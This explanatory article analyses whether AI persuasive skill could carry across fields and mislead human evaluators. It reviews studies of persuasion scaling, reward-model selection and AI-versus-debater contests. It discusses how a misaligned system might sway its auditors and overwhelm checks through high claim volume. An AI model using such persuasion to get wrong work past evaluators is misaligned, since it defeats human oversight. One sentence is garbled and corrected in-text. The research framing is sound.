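# AI persuasive ability as a general skill that could mislead human evaluators in every field

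## The argument and what it assumes

AI persuasion is intentional influence by an artificial intelligence system, through communication, on what someone believes or does. The system is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text. Most research on AI persuasion concerns elections, advertising, fraud and propaganda.

Persuasive ability also matters to AI safety because developers and users rely on people to check what AI systems produce, and a sufficiently persuasive system might convince them to accept incorrect work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that systems with misaligned objectives (aims that differ from those of the people in charge) could sway "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them". Here, an evaluator is a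 person, or a model standing in for one, who decides whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Examples include a programmer reviewing machine-written code and a paid rater choosing the better of two answers.

### Why checking AI work comes down to human judgement

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by whether people can demonstrate or judge the right behaviour. For the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate it and the system learns by imitation. For harder tasks, nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour, but people can recognise it. Their example is a robot with an unfamiliar body doing a backflip, where people compare attempts and training reinforces the ones they prefer. For still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find.

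In that last region, training still rewards whatever the evaluator approves, because the developer has no better signal, and the evaluator is sometimes wrong. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected models trained to predict human verdicts to judge most outputs in people's place. This does not remove the problem, because a model that predicts human verdicts well will also predict the mistaken ones.

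Where the mistakes fall depends on the field, because AI capability is jagged. A system can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find about equally difficult. Go was an early and extreme example of AI strength in one field. Irving and colleagues noted that when AlphaZero, a game-playing program, proposes a move, only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge its quality. When they wrote this, conversational programs were still far from human performance, so any ordinary reader could catch a chatbot talking nonsense, even though expert Go players could no longer judge a machine's individual moves.

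If oversight in general follows this pattern, it will fail one field at a time. Evaluators will stop catching errors in the fields where systems are furthest ahead of them, but will still catch errors elsewhere. This would be fairly manageable, because people could treat the first field to fail as a warning about the rest. One of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested depends on this unevenness. If people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they cannot judge. Irving and colleagues also distinguished a system's admitting ignorance on a question its judge cannot assess, which is a harmless failure, from a successful lie, which could be disastrous.

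### Four premises

The contrary argument starts from the same jaggedness and picks out one skill. Strength at Go threatens the checking of Go moves and nothing else. Strength at persuasion might threaten the checking of everything. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Persuasive skill carries over between subjects, so that a system able to argue well for a wrong answer in tax law can do the same in chemistry.
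2. Evaluators in all fields have similar resistance. Resistance is how strongly an evaluator's own knowledge and checks count against a wrong output, whatever anyone says in its favour.
3. Evaluators decide by conviction: they accept an output when they find the case for it convincing.
4. The skill is rising toward the persuasion threshold, the level at which evaluators in a field usually accept wrong outputs that a system argues for.

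If all four hold, evaluators in every field will begin to accept wrong outputs at about the same time, with no early failure in one field to alert evaluators in the rest. None of the works discussed here makes the whole argument. Its parts appear across several years of writing, mostly in support of other conclusions.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, gave the plainest description of a fully general skill. He predicted systems that take any conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes gave a reason to expect something similar. She guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and feigned fellow-feeling, which are not specific to any subject, and less on careful argument.

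Her point about training seems to me-too-familiar crowds of raters the stronger one.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled and should be struck. It should read: "Her point about training is the stronger one."]

Developers can train a system to be persuasive by asking labellers, the people paid to rate outputs, whether it persuaded them, but training it to give correct explanations requires experts in each domain to check them. Barnes estimated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations to train on. A commenter on her post observed that labellers can say whether they were persuaded as easily in philosophy as in any other area, although hardly anyone can say what makes a philosophical explanation correct. Persuasive ability might therefore vary less between subjects than other abilities do, because the same cheap feedback is available for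 every subject. It is still unclear whether skill learned on labellers would carry over to specialists, since the audience changes as well as the subject.

Trust can also carry an AI's persuasive power from one field to another. Barnes described an assistant that gives reliable information on everyday matters where its user knows the truth, which leads the user to believe it on matters where they don't. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, develops this idea by arguing that many of the incentives to believe a useful AI adviser are "independent of the specific belief" at issue.

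There is much less evidence to cite for the assumption that evaluators in different fields are similarly resistant to persuasion. The closest support is an evolutionary argument in Barnes that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by not falling for manipulation, so there should be few easy ways to manipulate people now. Evaluators in every field would share such an evolved defence. But resistance also depends on how well evaluators can check the work, which varies by field. A programmer can run the code, while someone assessing an essay on ethics has no comparable test.

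Several of the same writers give reasons to expect resistance to persuasion to vary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the question of whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements can't easily be fact-checked. Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, which would make resistance vary from question to question even within a field. The 2026 forum post is pessimistic, but it does not predict that AI systems will convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

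The premise about conviction has better support, since it describes how some training works. In Irving and colleagues' debate proposal, which is meant to help evaluators who cannot judge alone, two agents compete to convince a human judge. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They hoped that the best strategy would be to reveal subtle considerations and not to mislead, and they pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) already produces agents that fool their reward functions. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) also warned that rewarding outputs that persuade readers could exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance. But the role of conviction varies. For example, a reviewer who accepts code because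 it passed a set of tests only needs to be convinced that the tests cover enough.

Barnes defined "highly competent persuasion" as a level of AI skill to watch for. In her definition, a person from a present-day industrialised society is warned that the AI may lie and can fabricate images, and can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI reaches the level if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort, and called her numbers "very made-up". Hackenburg and colleagues have since reported that AI outperformed expert human persuaders in text conversation, but this does not show that AI has reached a level at which evaluators fail.

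One of her reasons for doubt is that people may not go on believing what they say right after a conversation. This carries less weight when the target is an evaluator, who often gives a verdict right after reading the argument. Once the output has passed, it makes little difference if the evaluator's conviction fades.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The premises don't distinguish between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence for the other person to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and Jones and Bergen treat deception, which induces false beliefs, as one form of it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the two on the grounds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

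If AI systems became better only at rational persuasion, and evaluators examined the evidence competently, the improvement would help right outputs more than wrong ones, and checking would improve. The argument holds only if the skill also helps wrong outputs. The skill could be outright manipulation, or the selection of true facts with a slant that the evaluator fails to notice. Jones and Bergen give selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

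Misleading people by selecting true facts also somewhat weakens the idea that persuasion is a general skill. An AI can flatter a chemist without knowing any chemistry, but it needs to know a fair amount to choose the true facts that will mislead one, and jagged systems know some fields better than others.

The word "intentional" needs care when applied to software. Jones and Bergen describe an approach that avoids claims about a model's inner life and traces its apparently goal-directed behaviour to examples in the training text, direct reward for persuading, or an instruction to persuade. Under this approach, a model can count as persuading when training has rewarded it for winning approval, even if nobody asked it to mislead.

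### An illustration with odds

The following illustration was made for this text, and its numbers are invented. An evaluator looks at an output that is in fact wrong and begins with even odds, a 50% belief that it is right. The evaluator's own checks count against the output by some factor *R*, the resistance. The system's argument counts in its favour by some factor *P*. Multiplying the even starting odds by both effects gives

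$$\text{odds that the output is right} = \frac{P}{R}, \qquad \text{belief} = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the evaluator's checks give evidence of 100 to 1 against the output in field A, 3 to 1 in field B and 1 to 1 in field C, where the evaluator has no useful check.

| Field | Checks against the output | Belief with no argument | Belief with persuasion worth 10 to 1 | Belief with persuasion worth 1,000 to 1 |
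|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 to 1 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| B | 3 to 1 | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| C | 1 to 1 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

The skill in this example is general, since the system is equally persuasive in every field. But persuasion worth 10 to 1 misleads evaluators in B and C and barely affects those in A. Only the much stronger persuasion misleads evaluators in all three. When a general skill meets unequal resistance, evaluators therefore fail field by field, which is the pattern the argument was supposed to rule out. The same pattern appears when resistance is equal but the skill isn't general, because evaluators then fail first in the fields where the system argues best.

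The time between failures depends on how fast persuasive force grows. Suppose evaluators accept an output once their belief reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Field C then fails when *P* reaches 9, field B at 27 and field A at 900. If persuasive force doubled every year, B would fail about 1.6 years after C, and A about 6.6 years after C. If it grew tenfold every year, A would fail two years after C. Very fast progress can therefore make it roughly true that the fields fail at "about the same time", even if their resistance differs greatly.

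The formula also treats checks and persuasion as separate, but they may not be. A persuasive system might talk an evaluator in field A out of running the decisive test, which would shrink the 100 to 1 ratio and narrow the difference between the fields. But if a check settles the matter and the evaluator always runs it, no level of persuasion would be enough to mislead them.

A more basic objection is that an argument deserves a weight of 10 to 1 only if the evaluator would meet one that convincing ten times as often for a right output as for a wrong one. If the evaluator knows that the system could argue equally well for a wrong answer, the argument's convincingness is no evidence either way. Its proper weight is then 1 to 1, which returns belief to 1%, 25% and 50%. (Any fact in the argument that the evaluator can verify still counts, but as part of the checks.) *Persuasion Tools* (Center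 on Long-Term Risk) records a similar reply to Wei Dai, that people without trusted filters might dismiss elaborate arguments out of hand.

So the argument assumes that evaluators either don't know how persuasive the system is, or know and are persuaded anyway. Evaluators who discount what the system says lose its honest explanations along with its dishonest ones, and in field C they can then only guess at random. According to the 2026 forum post, people who distrust very capable AI systems will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them.

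Discounting a system's arguments also doesn't help against trust that comes from its good record. If a system has been right 99 times in 100, an evaluator may reasonably start with odds of 99 to 1 that its next output is right. If that output is wrong, the checks in field A lower the evaluator's belief in it only to about 50%, and those in field B only to 97%, before the system makes any argument.

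### Thresholds that developers have written

Two large developers have put persuasion thresholds into their safety rules. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for measuring dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion when it was released in December 2023. It graded models from low to critical, and critical meant that a model could create content able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in the April 2025 revision and left it to its usage policies and misuse investigations.

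Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a harmful manipulation level to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results the company published for Gemini 3 Pro.

Both thresholds concern harm to the public. A model could fall well short of both and still persuade the specialists who check its work to accept wrong answers, because it only needs to be persuasive enough to outweigh the checks they actually make.

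## What has made language models more persuasive

The premise that persuasive skill is rising has more measurements supporting it than the other three premises do. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which changes make a model more persuasive, and by how much. Their three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

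Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one policy question on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A model's effect is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between the average final rating of the people it talked to and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. No answer to a policy question counted as wrong, so participants did not have to catch a wrong answer, as an evaluator might.

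The table gives the separate effect of each change, next to the persuasive effect without it.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without it (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in a model's first stage of training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, companies' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
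| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | 8.5 |

### Size, instructions and personalisation

Size here means the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. To isolate its effect, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of openly available models the same ordinary chat training, and found that persuasive effect rose by 1.83 pp for every tenfold increase in computation. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished by their own undisclosed methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although outside estimates suggest that those two used roughly five and twelve times as much pre-training computation. The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o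 by 3.50 pp in a direct comparison, which is more than the 3.19 pp that the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

OpenAI hasn't made public what it changed between the two versions. The company may have worked on persuasiveness, or the gain may have been a side effect of training for something else. A routine update can add more persuasive power than moving to a far larger model would, which makes the danger harder to foresee.

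Instructions mattered almost as much. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. The most effective, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the gain to the number of factual claims a model makes. This is some evidence against Barnes's guess that persuasion rests mainly on standard tactics and feigned fellow-feeling, at least in conversations about policy.

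Personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points on average across the methods the researchers tried, and never more than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Tailoring only helps if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that they mostly respond to the same ones. This slightly supports the premise that people are similarly resistant to persuasion, but only for ordinary adults talking about politics.

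The evidence conflicts on whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the levers study, however, talking with GPT-4o added 2.94 percentage points to the 6.1-point effect of reading a 200-word message, and talking with GPT-4.5 added 3.60 points to a 6.9-point effect. The levers study was much larger, so its result deserves more weight. If it holds for evaluators, those who can question a system about its work may be easier to mislead than those who only read its output.

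### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is any training that follows pre-training, and companies use it to turn a predictor of text into a helpful assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of using it to make models more persuasive. In the first, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

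The second way used a reward model, a separate model that scores text. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model itself did not change, so all of the gain came from selecting replies. Reinforcement learning would use such scores to train the persuading model itself.

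Using a reward model to select among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 percentage points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' finished models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to find a much better one. Hackenburg and colleagues think their procedure understates what a reward model could do, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

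The only feedback in this process was ratings from ordinary people, so nothing in it rewarded being right. Barnes expected this kind of cheap signal to make persuasion easy to train. At the price she assumed, the conversations used to train the reward model would cost under $200,000.

The same reward model was used for issues as different as housing, taxation and national security, so what it learned was not specific to a single policy. But this is limited evidence of a general skill, because every issue was political and the training conversations covered the same issues as the tests. A stricter test would be to train the reward model on politics and then use it to select arguments in another field, such as medicine.

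### Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

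When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions to use facts and evidence, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 12.53 points less accurate than the older one. Imitation, which had not made models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.89 points.

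Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. It was 15.9 percentage points on average and 26.1 percentage points among people who had disagreed at the start. With those settings, 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

The false claims look more like a by-product than a cause of the models' persuasiveness. Across conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one large model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points.

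Still, false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. Inventing facts takes much less knowledge of a field than selecting true ones that mislead, so a system could persuade people this way even in fields it knows poorly. However, the participants were members of the public in a nine-minute chat, with no reason to look anything up. A chemist might recognise an invented reaction at once and mark the output down for it.

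### Why larger models wrote better single messages

Many of the same researchers had earlier studied model size in a simpler setting. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, and showed them to 25,982 US adults, each of whom saw at most one message. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an assumed 300 billion for the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

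An average-sized model moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a further gain of about 2.9 points. Returns therefore diminish, since going from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds roughly as much as going from 1 to 10 billion but costs far more. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

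The researchers then asked what the larger models were doing better. Of the features they measured in each message, only a score they called task completion predicted persuasiveness. Length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language and emotional language did not. A message earned one point for being legible, one for staying on topic, and one for arguing for its assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no persuasive effect, while between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. Small models often lost points, and the two largest had perfect scores.

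Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for task completion, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. Small models more often write messages that wander off topic or argue for the wrong side, and these messages rarely persuade, which lowers the small models' average. Among models that can reliably follow instructions, the study found no clear further benefit from size.

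On that reading, much of the apparent growth in persuasive skill came from general competence at following instructions and writing coherent English. Models need that competence to persuade anyone, but it stops being a source of improvement once they have it. The researchers caution that they had not planned the analysis in advance or varied task completion at random, and that the score may be a proxy for some other quality they did not measure.

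In the levers study, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.50 percentage points, and a reward model made a small Llama model as persuasive as a much larger system. Persuasiveness can therefore rise without an increase in size, and developers can train it directly. These results fit the idea that persuasion is a distinct skill better than the single-message results do, although the GPT-4o update may have improved many other abilities too.

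The two studies also differ on how much more persuasive larger models would be. For single messages, the best-fitting curve flattens out and predicts that a model with a hundred times the parameters of the largest ones would gain only about 1.25 pp. A curve that fitted somewhat worse allows gains of perhaps 5 pp. The levers study, which used conversations, found no sign of flattening, and each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount throughout the range. A 200-word message may leave a capable model too little room to use its advantages.

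### Measured gains from 2021 to 2026

The record of comparisons between AI and human persuasion is short. Hackenburg and colleagues write that early systems could not match the rhetorical performance of the professional debaters they faced. Project Debater, which IBM described in 2021, belongs to this early generation. Results improved with large language models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that ChatGPT wrote more persuasive political messages tailored to the reader than its predecessor, GPT-3.

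*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. But about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, with models more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

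Hölbling and colleagues could not establish which settings those were. When they tested the model, the format and the subject separately, none made a significant difference. Results for politics and health, for example, were almost equal, as we would expect if persuasion were a general skill. When they analyzed all three factors together, models did better in health than in politics and better in conversation than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and they warn that it may fit noise, so we cannot tell from it whether persuasive skill carries over between subjects.

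Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *This House Debates AI*, in which a skilled opponent could answer back. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the 500 verdicts and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters. Chance could move that win rate by four points either way, so the result is best described as a draw.

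Raters scored the model above its opponents on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness. A model like this could mislead an evaluator who takes fluent presentation as a sign of good work. These raters apparently did not make that mistake, since the model would have won more often if they had.

Several of these results are out of date, because AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions in contests held in 2026. Project Debater's shortfall and Llama's sixth place describe systems that others have since passed. The meta-analysis is still a fair summary of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its finding of no overall advantage no longer describes the strongest systems in conversation. However, the 2026 contests did not let a human opponent reply to the AI, so they don't show how a current model would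 do in an Oxford-style debate. They also tested conversation, so they don't overturn the result on single messages.

### Gradual growth or a threshold

Most of these measurements suggest that persuasiveness grows gradually, by one or two percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation, with larger steps when developers change the final stages of a model's training. The one sharp threshold in the data is at the low end, where a model becomes able to write a coherent message for the side it was assigned, and systems passed it years ago. The AI systems in the 2026 contests moved opinion by about 13 or 14 percentage points, below the 15.9 points that the levers study reached with models available by May 2025, although the two studies used different issues and control groups.

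If agreement with a policy can stand for belief that an output is right, the odds used in the first section's illustration give a rough measure of how fast persuasive force has grown. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o would move a person who starts at 50% to 58.6%, or odds of 1.42 to 1, and the March 2025 version would move the same person to 61.8%, or 1.62 to 1. Persuasive force therefore grew by about 14% in under eight months, or about 23% a year. At that rate, field A in the illustration would fail more than 20 years after field C, compared with 6.6 years if persuasive force doubled every year.

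The comparison between political persuasion and misleading evaluators is loose, and could be wrong in either direction. People have reasons for their politics that arguments don't change, whereas an evaluator with no view of an output might be swayed much more. Hackenburg and colleagues also list limits on future growth in persuasiveness, but these may not protect evaluators. They doubt that people outside a paid survey will sit through long, fact-heavy conversations with an AI, but reading such material is an evaluator's job. They also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If such limits exist, they might still be too high to stop a model from getting a wrong answer past someone who cannot check it.

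A gradual increase in persuasiveness can also change verdicts fairly suddenly, because an evaluator either accepts an output or rejects it. If most evaluators in a field are just short of being convinced, a gain of two or three points could change many of their decisions at once. Average shifts in political opinion don't show how close evaluators in any field are to being convinced.

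## AI systems against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The best evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from contests that Hackenburg and colleagues held between October 2025 and May 2026. They reported the results in June 2026, then revised the paper in November, changing its title and adding a follow-up survey. The four experiments cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (the listeners). The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

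Three of the experiments concerned opinions on UK policy and measured a persuader's effect in percentage points (pp), in the same way as the 2025 levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Software randomly matched listeners with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, typically 14 minutes. Listeners were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, all instructed to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study.

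### Results against each group of people

| Human persuaders | Preparation and hourly pay | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None; £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 13 tournament conversations; £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations; £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance; £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
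| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 further hours with a coaching tool; £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find the most persuasive of them, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy stances everyone would argue for, so the choice of issues favoured them. The canvassers, who talk to strangers for a living on behalf of charities and other causes, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

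Selection and practice made people more persuasive, but no group or individual came close to AI's 13 or 14 percentage points. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 below AI's. Their method pulls extreme individual estimates toward the group average, which is sensible when each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations but could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by the usual statistical test, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce.

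The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had received, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

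The fourth experiment measured donations, because effects on opinion don't reliably predict effects on behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's listeners gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers' listeners, or about 15 pence more each. An earlier version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 percentage points.

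This result is some evidence for a general skill, since raising money is a different craft from arguing about policy and AI beat specialists at both. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven tactics that the researchers thought might lead people to give, although its instructions asked for only one, concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The AI may have used all seven tactics better, or listeners who enjoyed the conversation may have given it higher marks for everything. The researchers also wrote new instructions for fundraising, so people did part of the work of adapting the AI's skill to the new task.

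### How claim volume produces the lead

AI's advantage in the policy contests seems to come mostly from how much information it delivers. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems replied almost at once and averaged 294 words. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five after it, judging by the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

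To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues had some listeners in the second experiment talk to an AI that wrote about 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The models didn't keep to exact word limits, so the researchers adjusted each model's target every day until its average length matched the debaters'. This constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Its effect was 4.2 pp smaller than the unconstrained AI's, and its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with a margin of error under 2 pp.

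The constrained conversations had almost as many turns as the unconstrained ones (6.4 against 6.5), so less contact time can't explain the drop. Listeners' ratings of their partner also suggest that information explains it. Ratings of argument strength and of how much the listener had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by a little over half as much. Listeners also found the slower AI more human.

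The number of claims also tracked persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders. When the researchers plotted each group's effect against the logarithm of its average number of claims, the claims accounted for 89% of the differences between groups. A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. The results for the constrained AI give a rough size for that amount:

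$$\text{gain per doubling} = \frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6 \text{ pp}.$$

This figure fits the coaching result quite well. A 54% rise in claims should have added about 1.6 pp, and the observed gain of 1.0 is well within the uncertainty. The figure does not fit the tie between the coached debaters and the constrained AI, because the AI made 12 claims against fewer than five and should have led by about 3.6 pp. The debaters therefore seem to have got more out of each claim, by choosing better ones or by using them better. This suggests that AI won by making more claims, and that elite human arguers may still make better arguments. The arithmetic is crude, because the constraint also changed the length and speed of messages, and either could have mattered.

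Limiting the length of AI explanations might therefore protect evaluators somewhat. The constraint removed about 30% of AI's persuasive effect, but the remaining effect, roughly 9.7 percentage points, was as large as the best-prepared people could achieve. Shortening messages also reduced the number of claims by less than the number of words. The constrained AI wrote more than 80% fewer words per message but made two-thirds fewer claims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, an AI told to be as brief as it could while still persuading wrote 52% fewer words and made about a third fewer claims.

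Newer models may also be making more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the rate in the levers study, although it used the same persuasion instructions and a subset of the same issues. The most obvious explanation is a newer model, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Under the logarithmic pattern, each further claim adds less, so going from 37 to 74 claims would add no more than going from 3 to 6 did, and at some point a reader would stop taking them in.

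Persuasive skill could plausibly carry over between subjects through the number of claims a model makes, because a model can produce many claims about anything it has read about. The skill would probably be weakest where evaluators can test the work directly, such as by running a piece of code, because extra claims in the code's favour don't change the result.

### Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy

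Listeners barely noticed when the persuaders' claims were false, which makes the high volume of claims more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web, and found a correlation of just 0.05 between measured inaccuracy and listeners' perception of it. Measured inaccuracy therefore accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in perceived inaccuracy.

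Accuracy varied widely between the AI models, so there were differences for listeners to notice. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. Mistakes by the automated checker would lower the correlation somewhat, so listeners may have been a little more perceptive than the figure suggests.

Rational persuasion is reassuring only if listeners scrutinise the evidence, and listeners in these conversations scrutinised very little of it. The AI made a claim every 23 seconds on average. If checking one claim takes three minutes, checking all 37 from a 14-minute conversation would take nearly two hours. A persuader can therefore hide nothing and still leave most claims unchecked, by making more of them than the listener has time to examine.

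The listeners had no specialist training or tools for checking claims, and nobody had asked them to find errors. The correlation of 0.05 comes from people having a conversation, and people whose job is to find mistakes would presumably do better.

### Consistency across issues and listeners

AI led the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The issues included the monarchy, physician-assisted suicide, the state pension age, the return of museum objects and a peace deal in Ukraine. The relevant facts have little in common, so knowing one topic well does not explain the lead.

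All ten stances were of the same kind, though. Each was a proposal for the UK with a stated drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. Listeners weighed up what they valued, and none of the stances was true or false in the way a diagnosis or a proof is. The results show that persuasive skill carries over within British politics, although the largest lead was about three times the smallest. They don't show whether it carries over from politics to chemistry.

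Hackenburg and colleagues also used 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics to divide the listeners into 49 subgroups. AI's lead was statistically reliable in 45 of them. Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly changed the size of the lead. One was the listener's initial opinion. The lead was 8.7 percentage points among people fairly opposed to the stance (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among people fairly favourable to it (at the 75th). This may be partly because people who already agree with a stance can't move as much further towards it.

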